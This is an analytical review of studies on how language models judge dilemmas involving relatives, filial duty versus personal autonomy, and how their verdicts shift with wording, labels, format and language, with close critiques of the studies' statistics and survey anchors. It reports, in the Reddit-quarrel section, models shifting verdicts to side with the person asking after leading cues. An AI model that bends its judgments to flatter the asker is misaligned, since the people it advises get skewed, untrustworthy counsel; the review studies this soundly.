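Sauter and Schirmer also tested 20 of the scenes on 132 people. Each person saw one version of a scene, either the base or a variant. The researchers treated the share who chose to break the rule as the human counterpart of a model's probability of breaking it. People broke the rule 57% of the time when the beneficiary was a stranger and 69% of the time when it was someone close.

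The relational shift was the largest of the three at 0.122, followed by 0.105 for vivid suffering and 0.083 for stated results, which is the reverse of the models' order. However, the confidence intervals overlap heavily, so a second survey could easily produce a different order.

The participants were unpaid volunteers, 86% of them European and 71% under 35. The instructions told them to go with their gut feeling. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that this may have favoured emotional and relational responses over weighing consequences, which takes more deliberation. With more time to think, people might change their answers less when a brother is involved.

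The human shift of 0.122 comes from 20 scenes and the models' shift of 0.05 from many more, so the two figures don't show that people bend more than twice as far as models. The appendix compares models and people on the same 20 scenes, but it gives only correlations and omits the models' average shift on those scenes, which is needed to compare the size of the shifts.

The survey used scenes under four rules: do not kill, do not deprive of freedom, do not break the law, and do your duty. The models' average relational shift under those rules, weighted by the number of scenes, is again about 0.05, so the mix of rules does not explain the gap between models and people. The choice of scenes within each rule still might. The confidence interval for people runs from 0.05 to 0.19, so its lower end is roughly equal to the models' average.

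Family also explains only part of the difference between the models' answers and people's. Across the 108 scenes with all three variants, the models broke the rule for strangers about 39% of the time, compared with 57% for the people surveyed. If the scenes are comparable, most of the gap already exists when only strangers are involved. A user who finds a chatbot too rigid about her brother may mainly be noticing how strictly it applies rules to anyone.

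### Do models shift in the same scenes as people?

The correlations in the appendix measure whether the scenes that moved people most also moved a given model most, not how far the model shifted. A value of 1 means that the model ranks the scenes exactly as people do, and 0 means no relation. A model that shifted a tenth as far as people could therefore still score 1.

| Model family | Rank correlation with people's relational shifts |
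|---|---|
| Meta | Llama-2-7B −0.214; Llama-3-8B 0.252; Llama-3.1-8B 0.163; Llama-3.1-70B 0.429 |
| Mistral and models built on it | Mistral-7B −0.235; Mixtral-8x7B 0.325; Zephyr-7B −0.053; OpenHermes-2.5 0.181 |
| Alibaba | Qwen1.5-7B 0.102; Qwen2-7B 0.468; Qwen3-4B 0.284; Qwen3-8B 0.390 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-LLM-7B 0.286; DeepSeek-V3 0.320; DeepSeek-V3.1 0.279 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku 0.085; Claude Haiku 4.5 0.260; Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.091 |
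| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini 0.281; GPT-4.1 mini −0.092; GPT-4.1 0.275; GPT-5.1 0.026 |

Eighteen of the 22 rank correlations are positive, which suggests some overlap, but the median is only about 0.26. With 20 scenes, a correlation must be about 0.45 or higher for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Only Qwen2-7B reaches that level, and one such result among 22 models is not surprising.

The human figures for single scenes are very noisy, so the low correlations do not show that the models misjudge relationships. If the 132 people were spread evenly over the four versions, about 33 saw each one, and the typical error in the human shift for a single scene is about 0.12, as large as the average shift. Even a model that matched the public perfectly would have only a mediocre correlation with these figures.

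### Where closeness counted for more

Sauter and Schirmer also read through the scenes where the relationship changed people's answers a lot and those where it hardly did. People shifted most when the relationship turned them from an onlooker into a caregiver, as when they would break a law for a parent. Many models shifted less or inconsistently in such scenes, and the researchers conclude that models underweight relational bonds. But when closeness came with a clear duty of care, some of the stronger models shifted as people did, for example on whether to intervene in a sibling's rehabilitation.

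Models also erred in the other direction, often favoring the family member more in some scenes where people held firm because a family tie did not override a professional duty. Sauter and Schirmer think the models were reacting to the label. This part of their analysis gives examples but no counts, so it cannot establish how common either error is. It does suggest that models may give weight to family in the wrong scenes, as well as giving it too little weight overall.

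The results for each rule point to a further complication. The table leaves out three rules with five or fewer relational scenes each.

| Rule | Relational scenes | Average shift across models |
|---|---|---|
| Do not deprive of pleasure | 14 | 0.157 |
| Do not deprive of freedom | 17 | 0.084 |
| Do your duty | 25 | 0.062 |
| Do not break the law | 34 | 0.045 |
| Do not kill | 49 | 0.041 |
| Do not disable | 20 | 0.039 |
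| Do not deceive | 20 | 0.027 |

The two largest shifts are for the pleasure and freedom rules. In one scene that Scherrer and colleagues wrote by hand for the freedom rule, a friend with a gambling addiction is about to squander all their money, and "you" can freeze the account. The person you help is also the person whose freedom you take away. If many scenes under these two rules work like this, the large shifts reflect a readiness to overrule people close to you for their own good, without harming any outsider. That would be an answer based on the relationship, but it would override the duty to respect the friend's autonomy and have little to do with impartiality.

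Deception has the smallest shift in the table, which fits Kirgis's hypothesis that honesty outweighs loyalty in models' judgments. With 20 scenes, though, the difference between 0.027 and 0.04 is too small to be strong evidence.

### Why the same models report relatives

In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, models nearly always favoured reporting, whoever the offender was. This may be consistent with models bending for family, because a model can favour reporting in most cases and still favour it less often for relatives. Suppose a model favours reporting 98% of strangers and 92% of relatives. Both reporting ratios are close to the maximum, but closeness has lowered the ratio by 0.06, about as much as in Sauter and Schirmer's scenes. Kim and colleagues did find that reporting fell as the relationship to the offender got closer.

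A shift of 0.06 may even be a larger effect when the starting probability is close to 1. In the invented example, the odds of reporting fall from 49 to 1 for strangers to 11.5 to 1 for relatives, a drop by a factor of more than four. A rise in rule-breaking from 0.40 to 0.46 multiplies the odds by less than 1.3. Which model gives family more weight therefore depends on whether we compare probabilities or odds, and neither is obviously the right choice.

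The two kinds of case probably also differ in substance. Sauter and Schirmer's variants mostly involve helping a relative in need, while Kim and colleagues' prompts involve shielding one who has done wrong. Anyone who cares about suffering has a reason to help a relative in need, and closeness strengthens that reason. With an offender, loyalty is the only reason to help, and it usually conflicts with a victim's interests. A model that gave family the same modest weight in both cases would sometimes break a rule to help a sick brother and would almost always report a violent one.

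The division is not exact. Scherrer and colleagues' hand-written dilemmas include one in which a police officer catches a best friend stealing clothes and must choose between filing a report and talking quietly with the friend. Any variant like this, involving a personal relationship, would be a case of shielding and would count toward the average for "do your duty".

The experiments also differ in ways unrelated to helping or shielding. Sauter and Schirmer chose dilemmas without a clear answer, whereas most of the crimes in the whistleblower experiment have an obvious one. Kim and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other kinds of dilemma. They also state the crime as a fact, which removes one way people protect their relatives. In *But he's my brother*, Lee and Holyoak asked participants to imagine witnessing a possible offence by a stranger or by their own brother.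 When the facts were ambiguous, participants interpreted them in the brother's favour. A model can't do this if the prompt says that the brother broke into the house.

### An experiment that would separate helping from shielding

To test the explanation, researchers would need to compare helping a relative with shielding one, keeping the relative, the offence and the harm the same. Suppose you work in a pharmacy and your brother needs a drug he cannot afford. In the helping version, you can take a box for him. In the shielding version, he has already taken the box, and you can report him or say nothing. The brother's need and the pharmacy's loss are the same in both. Matching versions would replace the brother with a customer you do not know.

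The quantity of interest is the difference between two shifts:

(help brother − help stranger) − (shield brother − shield stranger)

If a model took the drug in 30% of answers for a stranger and 45% for the brother, and kept silent in 30% for a stranger and 36% for the brother, the result would be 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09. A clearly positive value across many scenes would support the explanation, while a value near zero would mean the contrast between the published results comes from something else, such as the one-sided crimes or uncertainty over whose relative the offender is.

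Taking a box is an act, while keeping silent is an omission. The design therefore needs versions where you help your brother by an omission, such as not correcting a delivery error in his favour, and shield him by an act, such as lying to the manager. To avoid a ceiling effect, the researchers should also set the loss at a size where models are divided about strangers in both versions.

Tests should also vary the severity of the offence. The Psychonomic Society's *Am I my brother's keeper*, a summary of Lee and Holyoak's work, reports that their experiments varied both the relationship (stranger or brother) and the offence (misdemeanour or felony). The same design would suit models, and giving people identical scenes would provide the direct comparison that is now missing. About 550 people would have to answer each version to reduce the typical error for a single scene from 0.12 to 0.03.

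The researchers should publish the models' answers about strangers alongside how far the answers shift for family. McManus, Mason and Young (2021) found that people who endorse family values and group loyalty see stronger obligations to help relatives, while people who endorse doing good for everyone alike see stronger obligations to help strangers. A small shift could therefore come from a model that rates the obligation to help as weak even for relatives, or from one that rates it as nearly as strong for strangers as for relatives.

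## The view that models favour personal autonomy over filial duty

The experiments described so far mostly set a relative's interests against a rule or an outsider's interests. Disputes over whom a grown daughter should marry, or whether she should take a job abroad, usually involve only the family. On the view discussed here, models tend to favour the individual in such disputes, treating the decision as the daughter's own and her parents' wishes as one thing for her to consider.

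The main evidence that models favour personal autonomy over filial duty is the audit that Jeripity Venkata published in April 2026, which is the source of the dilemma about the student who hates the degree. One earlier result suggests the opposite, since the models Yuan and colleagues tested usually chose the community over the individual. The whistleblower results cannot support the view, because they concern impartial duty rather than personal choice.

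### Ten dilemmas, ten countries and 840 answers

Jeripity Venkata put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three of the dilemmas, including the student's, concern what grown children owe their parents. In the second, a family presses the user to marry a suitable person the user feels nothing for. In the third, the eldest child has a career-changing offer from abroad, but the parents are visibly struggling and the younger siblings cannot manage alone.

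The other seven dilemmas have less to do with filial duty. They involve a husband who wants his wife to give up her career, an unhappy marriage with young children, a family that opposes therapy, a religious event that clashes with a professional opportunity, a dismissive doctor, a mistaken manager, and a relative who is harming outsiders.

The users come from ten countries, and the prompts vary in language and in whether the user names a country:

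| Condition | Language | Does the user name a country? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | No |
| 2 | Local language | No |
| 3 | Local language | Yes, as in "I am from India" |
| 4 | English | Yes |

The first condition serves only as an American baseline, while each of the other nine countries has the remaining three conditions. Each dilemma therefore has 1 + (9 × 3) = 28 versions, and 10 dilemmas put to 3 models give 28 × 10 × 3 = 840 answers. The two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer on the audit's five-point scale, where 5 is the most individualist, and the audit averages their scores.

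To compare the advice with local opinion, Jeripity Venkata used the World Values Survey, an academic project whose interviewers ask representative samples in many countries about family, religion, work and politics. The audit pairs each dilemma with one survey question and converts a country's average answer to the same range of 1 to 5. This number is the country's anchor for that dilemma, and the main measure is a subtraction:

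gap = advice score − anchor

In the audit's worked example, a model's advice to an Indian woman whose husband wants her to stop working scores 3.9. The example compares this score with an anchor of 2.08, India's average over all five survey questions in the audit. The gap is 3.9 − 2.08 = +1.82, so the advice is more individualist than the survey would predict. However, the audit's appendix lists India's anchor for this dilemma as 1.00, which would make the gap +2.90.

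### The reported gaps

The gap averaged +0.76 over all 840 answers. It was +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. Among countries, Jeripity Venkata highlights Nigeria at +1.85, India at +0.82 and Japan at −0.43, the only negative figure.

The largest gaps by topic were +1.85 for the wife's career, +1.78 for the arranged marriage and +1.44 for the unhappy marriage. Of these, only the arranged marriage sets a grown child against parents. Jeripity Venkata reports that eight of the ten topics leaned individualist. The exceptions were the mistaken manager and the religious event, whose gap was close to zero.

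The student's degree and the eldest child's job abroad are therefore among the eight, but the text gives no separate figures for them. Each topic has 84 answers, so the ten topic gaps must average +0.76. Given the five published figures, the other five topics (the degree, the job abroad, therapy, the doctor and the harmful relative) average about +0.56. The two dilemmas that best describe a duty to parents are thus in a group whose average gap is much smaller than that of the marriage dilemmas.

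The models' answers about the harmful relative also leaned individualist, but this result belongs with the evidence on impartial duty, because reporting the relative protects people outside the family. The audit includes no count of how often the models recommended reporting.

### What the survey questions actually ask

Going by the audit's own description, its survey questions match its dilemmas only loosely. The audit uses a question about "obedience" to represent local views on both the job abroad and the harmful relative, and one about "divorce" to represent views on arranged marriage. A society could accept divorce and still expect parents to choose the first spouse.

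The actual problem is worse, because four of the five labels do not match the survey's master questionnaire.

| Dilemmas | Label in the audit | Question with that number in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Degree, manager, doctor | Authority (Q71) | Confidence in the government |
| Wife's career | Gender (Q75) | Confidence in universities |
| Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage | Divorce (Q45) | Whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing |
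| Job abroad, harmful relative | Obedience (Q31) | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| Therapy, religious event | Religion (Q6) | Importance of religion in one's life |

The anchors for "divorce" in Jeripity Venkata seem to follow opinions about authority, which suggests that the paper used the wrong data and did not just write down the wrong question numbers. In Japan, 80.6% of respondents called greater respect for authority a bad thing (World Values Survey, 2023), and the country's anchor is 5.00, the most individualist possible. In the United States, 12.1% called it bad and 55.4% called it good (World Values Survey, 2024), and the anchor is 2.10. The survey's question about whether divorce is justifiable is Q185, as the German data file confirms (World Values Survey, 2023).

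The scaling also has a fault. Jeripity Venkata explains an anchor of 5.00 as a national average at the very top of the response scale, which would require every Japanese respondent to have called greater respect for authority a bad thing. The audit's formula gives Japan about 4.6 when applied to the actual answers. Perhaps the calculation set the most extreme country at 5 and placed the others relative to it. If so, an anchor of 5 means "more individualist than other countries", while an advice score of 5 means "strongly individualist", and subtracting one from the other has no clear meaning.

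One of the better questions in the same survey asks whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, which is close to the eldest child's problem. *Family policy from a global perspective*, a journal article that maps the answers, reports strong agreement in all the African countries and many of the Asian ones. Disagreement was relatively high in Japan, Germany and the United States, but the average answer leaned slightly towards disagreeing only in Australia and New Zealand.

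Using this question would widen the gap between the models and local opinion on the job abroad. The anchors for that case are now 5.00 for Germany and 4.65 for the United States. Since neither country leans towards disagreeing, both anchors would drop to 3 or lower, and the gap would grow by at least 2 points for Germany and 1.65 for the United States. The audit may therefore understate how far the models depart from local opinion on care for parents. But this estimate is rough, because people who accept a duty of care may still think that the eldest child can take the job, send money and hire a nurse.

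### What the advice scores show by themselves

The advice scores do not depend on the survey, and the audit reports them separately by country. Combining them with the listed anchors reproduces the published gaps to within 0.03.

| Country | Average advice score | Average anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.15 |
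| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.70 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

The audit's own numbers show larger gaps for Russia, China and Brazil than for India, so the claim that Nigeria and India have the largest gaps is wrong. Advice to Indian users averaged 3.04, almost exactly the score that the judges' instructions define as balanced. Any evidence that models push Indians away from their families comes entirely from the anchors.

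Japan's negative gap also comes from its anchors. The advice to Japanese users scored about the same as the advice to Chinese and Mexican users, which counts against Jeripity Venkata's conclusion that models hold an outdated picture of Japan as a group-minded society. The models may still have expected Japanese users to be more family-minded than they are. When users wrote in English and named their country, the advice averaged 3.50 for Japan and 4.40 for Germany, although respondents in both countries were relatively likely to reject a duty to care for parents.

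The models still seem to favour the individual in most of these dilemmas, most strongly over whom to marry and whether a wife should work. The advice scores average about 3.8 across all the answers, well above the midpoint of 3. Adding the anchors back to the published gaps gives averages of about 4.3 for the wife's career, 4.2 for the arranged marriage and 3.9 for the unhappy marriage. The five topics without separate figures also average about 3.9.

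The difference between the models also holds, because all three answered the same prompts and the anchors cancel out when the models are compared. Gemini's advice was less individualist than Claude's or GPT-5.4's by more than 0.4 points.

### How far to trust the two judges

These results rest on scores from two language models used as judges, whose ratings correlate at only 0.575, so one judge's scores account for about a third of the variation in the other's. Averaging the two reduces random error but not a bias they share. If both judges rate "talk to your parents, then follow your own path" as mildly individualist while most people in Lagos would call it extreme, or the reverse, both scores will be off in the same direction.

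The judges' instructions also named the user's country, which might have influenced the scores. The audit allows a check on this because the Nigerian prompts without a stated country were in English, which made them identical to the American baseline prompts. Only the country named to the judges differed. The answers averaged 4.17 when the instructions named Nigeria and 4.23 when they named the United States. The difference is small, but the check covers only one pair of countries.

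DeepSeek-V3's separate scores for autonomy fit the view best. They averaged about 4.6 out of 5, which Jeripity Venkata calls the strongest signal in the data. Llama's autonomy scores clustered too closely around the middle to be useful, so this result comes from a single judge. A response could also score high for autonomy while advising someone to stay or recommending nothing.

The scores for family orientation are harder to interpret. They averaged 2.77, and Jeripity Venkata takes this to mean that the models gave family obligation too little weight. But the instructions in the appendix describe only one scale, on which 1 is strongly collectivist and 5 strongly individualist. If the judge applied that scale to family orientation, 2.77 would mean that the advice leaned slightly towards the family. The audit's heading for this result also calls family orientation "collectivist".

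The number of answers also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the 840 answers concern only ten dilemmas and answers to the same dilemma resemble each other. When Jeripity Venkata allowed for this, Claude's average gap stayed close to +0.9, but the test statistic fell from 10.8 to as low as 3.86. That is still far more than chance would explain, but it does not show that ten other dilemmas would give a similar result.

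### The person asking is always the one who wants out

Some of the dilemmas are not symmetrical, although Jeripity Venkata describes them that way, with neither option obviously correct. The student is failing, feels "suffocated every day" and has worked seriously on something else for years. The user whose family opposes therapy has had severe anxiety for almost a year, and a doctor has recommended treatment. Many people with a strong sense of filial duty would tell that user to see the therapist.

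The dilemma about the job abroad is a fairer test because the prompt describes the parents' need and the siblings' limits, and the user's only competing interest is a good career move. It is also one of the dilemmas for which a separate figure would be most useful.

In all the family dilemmas about a personal choice, the person asking wants something the family opposes. A model that takes the user's side would therefore appear to favour autonomy. Researchers could test for this by having a family member ask instead. The student's mother, for example, might write that she has spent her savings on a degree her son now wants to abandon, and ask what she should do. A model that tells her to let him choose favours autonomy, while one that helps her keep him enrolled favours the user.

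### The effect of language and a stated country

The effect of naming a country is clearest when answers in the same language are compared with and without it. On average, naming the country lowered the advice score from 3.94 to 3.74, but the change varied widely: −0.53 for Mexico, −0.45 for China, −0.40 for Nigeria, close to zero for Russia and Germany, and +0.17 for Brazil. These differences do not involve the anchors. They suggest that models adapt their advice to what they associate with a country, although each average is based on only 30 answers.

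The language of a prompt can have a similar effect to naming the user's country. Hindi prompts that named no country averaged 3.15, close to the 3.05 for English prompts from users who said they were from India. Japanese prompts that named no country averaged 3.90.

To isolate the effect of language, Jeripity Venkata compared local-language and English prompts that both named the country. In the local language, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's was 0.09 points more individualist, which could easily be chance. Given that three models were tested, Claude's result is borderline by the usual standard of statistical significance, and Gemini's falls short of it. Google Translate produced the translations, so odd phrasing may also explain some of the differences.

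A model can adapt its advice to a language without the advice fitting the people who speak it. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared a model's civic and moral judgments in several languages with survey data from the corresponding populations. The judgments varied with the language, but not in a way that reflected the real moral differences between countries.

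### A child's wishes and a parent's authority in a Chinese corpus

If models favoured autonomy mainly because of their Western developers, Chinese models should favour it less. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, report that Western models put autonomy first and Chinese models favour harmony, but *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese models. Both papers concern values in general, so neither establishes how a Chinese model would advise a son whose parents object to his plans.

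*C-VARC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 257,609 short rules of conduct based on China's official "core socialist values". A typical rule is that respecting the elderly and caring for the young are essential in a civilised society. The researchers used software to find pairs of rules on related subjects that seemed to contradict each other. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, then wrote five dilemmas for each of the 80,901 pairs. Each dilemma has one option that follows the first rule, one that follows the second, and a third as a distractor.

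Wu and colleagues gave 10,998 of these dilemmas to 17 models. In one of them, a child's preferences conflict with parental authority. GPT-4o, the Llama models and the Chinese models from the Qwen, Doubao and DeepSeek families favoured the child's preferences, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured parental authority. The Chinese models gave the answer one might have expected from Western models, and the split did not follow national lines.

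This is only one dilemma, and Wu and colleagues chose it because the models disagreed. It concerns a parent's authority over a ten-year-old, which most societies limit less than authority over an adult child, so it does not clearly test filial duty in grown children. Five Chinese annotators answered questions on other subjects, such as surrogacy and firearms, but not this dilemma. Siding with the child may also fit the corpus's own standard of Chinese values, because one of its 12 core values is freedom, which Wu and colleagues define as individual autonomy and choice within the law.

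At least two of the 17 models disagreed in 65.4% of the dilemmas, but a single dissenter is enough to count as a disagreement, so this figure by itself is compatible with near-consensus on most dilemmas. For example, if each model independently departed from a common answer 6% of the time, all 17 would agree in 0.94¹⁷ of the dilemmas, or about 35%, and the other 65% would count as disagreements. The real models are not independent in this way.

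### Personal preference against local custom

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, June 2026) gives a reason to doubt that models always favour personal wishes over social expectations. It presents models with scenes in which a person would rather not follow a local custom. For instance, a guest in India wants to start eating while the food is hot, though the custom is to wait for the host. The model must choose between following the custom and allowing the preference.

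The six models in the main comparison differed widely. Llama-3.1-8B most often let people follow their preference over the custom, followed by GPT-5.4-mini. Mistral-7B almost always chose the custom, even when both people in the scene preferred to ignore it, and the Qwen and DeepSeek models mostly did the same. OLMo-2-7B fell in between. The models were more willing to excuse people for reasons of identity, health or safety than for convenience or habit. They were also more permissive in scenes set in Western, English-speaking and Latin American countries than in those set in most of Asia and the Middle East.

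Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in similar scenes and what would be socially appropriate. When the models answered the same questions, Qwen, GPT and Llama chose the custom more often than people did, even though two of them had allowed personal preferences most readily in the main test. Only OLMo strongly favoured personal preference.

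This is evidence against a general preference for autonomy, but weaker evidence against a preference for it in major family decisions. Most of the scenes concern etiquette, such as how much to tip or whether to finish a meal. Waiting for a host requires almost no sacrifice, while giving up a career or marrying an unwanted partner requires a great one. A sensible adviser could recommend following the custom at dinner and refusing the marriage. Borah and colleagues also tested mostly small open models, while the audit tested large commercial ones.

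The human answers also show a weakness in the audit's method. Participants in India and Brazil allowed personal preference more often when they spoke for themselves than when they judged what was appropriate. Even a well-chosen survey question about duty may therefore make people seem stricter than they would be in their own lives. Participants also disagreed with each other most about scenes set in their own country. An average for India hides that disagreement, so a model that matched the average could still give many Indians advice they would reject.

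### Asking local people the same questions

The most direct test would be to give people in the ten countries the same dilemmas. Researchers could ask participants in Nigeria, India or Japan to write a reply to the eldest child in their own language, then mix these replies with the chatbots'. Local raters would score all the replies without knowing which came from people. This would measure the gap between the two sets of advice on one scale, without relying on a survey question about something else.

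The raters should record what each reply recommends separately from the reason it gives. "Take the job, because it is your life" and "take the job, because you can support your parents better from there" recommend the same act, but only the first rests on autonomy. The raters should also count compromises, such as going for two years or moving the parents as well. If chatbots recommended leaving about as often as local people but justified it by personal choice far more often, the view would hold for the reasons they give but not for their recommendations.

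Researchers should also vary how badly the parents need help, from slightly lonely to unable to live alone, and write versions in which the parents ask for advice as well as versions in which the child does. A model that favours autonomy over filial duty would still advise the child to leave when the parents' need is great enough that most local people would advise staying, and it would tell the parents to accept the child's decision.

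## The view that the answers depend on wording, format and language

Sceptics reject the assumption, shared by the three views described so far, that a model's answers are evidence of what it favours. Suppose a model tells the bookkeeper to report her father when the options are labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", but to keep quiet when they are labelled "(A)" and "(B)". Neither answer then reveals a preference between family loyalty and the duty to report, because a stable preference would not disappear when the question is rephrased. A researcher who used only one phrasing would mistake its effect for a preference.

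The sceptic can also explain why the studies' results differ. Models look strict in the whistleblower experiment, where they answer yes or no. They look somewhat partial in Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas, where they choose between two acts, and individualist in Jeripity Venkata's audit, where they give open advice. If format drives the answers, the results may not conflict, because there may be no underlying attitude to family behind them.

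### Swapped labels in the self-driving car dilemmas

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested this on dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. Each dilemma describes two outcomes, and the model picks the better one. They first repeated an earlier experiment on Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, with 50,000 dilemmas, and got almost identical results. The model seemed to prefer saving larger groups, older people and men, among others.

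Then they changed details that should not affect the answer. They swapped the labels and the order of the outcomes, and replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". With the letter labels, nearly all the model's apparent preferences reversed. It almost always either chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer.

A model that always picks the second option should show no preferences, so Oh and Demberg checked the dilemmas. The original program had distributed the outcomes unevenly between the two cases. For example, the outcome that spared the larger group was Case 1 in 6,256 dilemmas and Case 2 in 2,086, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would seem to favour larger groups 75% of the time.

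Oh and Demberg rewrote the program so that each kind of outcome was equally likely to come first. On this balanced set, one version of the open model OLMo chose "Case 2" in 99% of dilemmas and showed almost no preference on many of the characteristics. Larger models such as GPT-4 still showed some preferences, but many of these differed from those in the original experiment.

Next, they gave four models 16 versions of the prompt, combining eight phrasings with two sets of labels. The table shows how often a model's answers differed from its answers to the original prompt, and how often it gave the same answer to all 16 versions.

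| Model | Changed, "Case" labels | Changed, letter labels | Same in all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.8% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 19.7% | 41.3% | 0.01% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.1% | 41.6% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.4% | 25.4% | 12.6% |

The largest model was close to 100% accurate when one outcome killed people and the other spared them, so it understood the task. Oh and Demberg conclude that it cannot reason reliably about real dilemmas.

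That conclusion seems too strong. The 15 altered prompts changed about 21% of this model's answers on average. If those changes had been spread randomly across dilemmas, only about 3% of dilemmas would have kept the same answer throughout. The actual share was four times as high, so the model's answers were more stable on some dilemmas than on others. They were most consistent on saving more lives and saving humans over pets. An odd layout that put "(B)" before "(A)" changed the most answers, 52%, and also lowered the model's accuracy when the right answer was obvious.

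These models are now old, and none of the dilemmas tests loyalty to a relative, so the percentages are little evidence of how a current chatbot would advise the bookkeeper. The more lasting result is that a model's habit of picking one label can look like a moral preference when the set of questions is unbalanced.

### Retelling a quarrel from Reddit

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used conflicts much closer to family life. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel, often with a partner, relative or friend, and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B could blame the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or give no verdict.

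The researchers had another model rewrite the posts and then counted how many verdicts changed. They also ran the unaltered posts several times to see how often the models gave different verdicts on the same text.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same post again) | 8.3% |
| A small, irrelevant detail | 7.5% |
| A cue about who was right | 10.8% |
| The narrator's voice | 24.3% |
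| The position of the instructions | 22.5% |
| Explanation before verdict | 22.8% |
| No instructions or fixed verdicts | 55.0% |

Irrelevant details changed verdicts no more than repeating the question did, but retelling the post in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts. A first-person version without the forum's slang changed 21.3%. A daughter who writes "my father" may get a different verdict from a researcher who writes "a woman's father". That difference is not necessarily an error. As van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge, retelling a story can change how distant the people in it seem or what they appear to have intended, and both can matter morally.

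The figures for format are probably too high for ordinary posts, because the researchers tested format on a sample with equal numbers of four verdicts. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, and that verdict was the most stable. The 55% figure is also uncertain because a model sorted each open-ended reply into one of the five categories. Two people who sorted a sample of these replies agreed on only 66% of them, but on 89% when they just had to decide whether the reply blamed the narrator.

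The changes mostly favored the narrator, and that pattern is harder to dismiss. When the models received the post without a request for a verdict, the share of replies blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Across all the format changes, verdicts switched from blaming the narrator to clearing the narrator 1,715 times, and the other way 395 times. Open questions seem to make models side with the person asking, which may explain some of the individualist advice in Jeripity Venkata's audit.

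One post shows how an autonomy-based reason can appear after a small edit. A man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. After the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. DeepSeek explained that he should have respected her autonomy, although the edit had changed nothing about her choice. This case is extreme, since such cues changed few verdicts overall.

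Longer reasoning did not solve the problem. Four models built to reason before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts in the format test.

### Lying to a dying mother

*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) includes a dilemma that sets an obligation to family against a duty of honesty. In it, your mother has late-stage dementia and is in her final days. She wakes up terrified every morning and asks where her husband is, because she has forgotten that he died five years ago. You tell her that he is at the grocery store.

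The researchers tested whether a model contradicts itself while reasoning within one moral outlook. They wrote three versions of the question in terms of duty, three in terms of results and three in terms of character, and did the same for three other scenarios. Three fairly small open models answered. With help from AI agents, the researchers translated each answer into logical statements about what is obligatory or permitted, then compared the answers in pairs.

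In the dying mother scenario, seven of the nine pairs of answers to the duty versions conflicted, which is the source of the 78% contradiction rate in the paper's abstract. Only one of the nine pairs conflicted when the question was about results. Across all four scenarios, the average contradiction rate for the duty versions was 25%, and two scenarios had no conflicts.

In one duty version, the question is whether it is right to lie, with the argument that lying violates a universal duty of truthfulness. In another, the question is whether it is right to tell the truth, with the argument that doing so puts a rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. These are different arguments about opposite acts, so a sensible person might also answer them differently. The 78% therefore does not mean that the models kept switching between "lie to her" and "tell her the truth".

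In the published example, Llama-3.1-8B gave no clear answer to either question. Its first answer leaned towards comforting the mother, and its second listed considerations on both sides. Nokhiz and colleagues count the two answers as conflicting because the first bases rightness on motives and consequences, while the second bases it on weighing honesty against harm. Most readers would probably see two versions of the same hesitant opinion. With only nine pairs per outlook, the case is weak evidence that models have no settled view about lying to a parent.

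### The same dilemma in nine languages

A model's preference might also stay the same when a question is reworded in English but disappear when it is asked in Hindi. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, short stories in nine languages and asked them to rate how acceptable the main character's decision was from 1 to 5. For each story, Powdthavee averaged the ratings within each language and took the standard deviation of the nine averages, where 0 means that the language made no difference.

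Some stories depend on whether public institutions work. In one, a police officer stops an innocent driver and suggests a small payment, and the driver pays. The explicit version adds that contesting such charges is costly and rarely succeeds, while in the ambiguous version contesting them sometimes works and sometimes doesn't. The control stories are about private deception, unfair sharing, and conflicts between loyalty and honesty. In one of the loyalty stories, a person stays silent about a close friend's serious mistake at work.

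The ratings differed more between languages in the ambiguous stories than in the controls (p = 0.007; chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference). In the explicit stories, they did not differ reliably more than in the controls. But Powdthavee's main planned comparison, between ambiguous and explicit stories, was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

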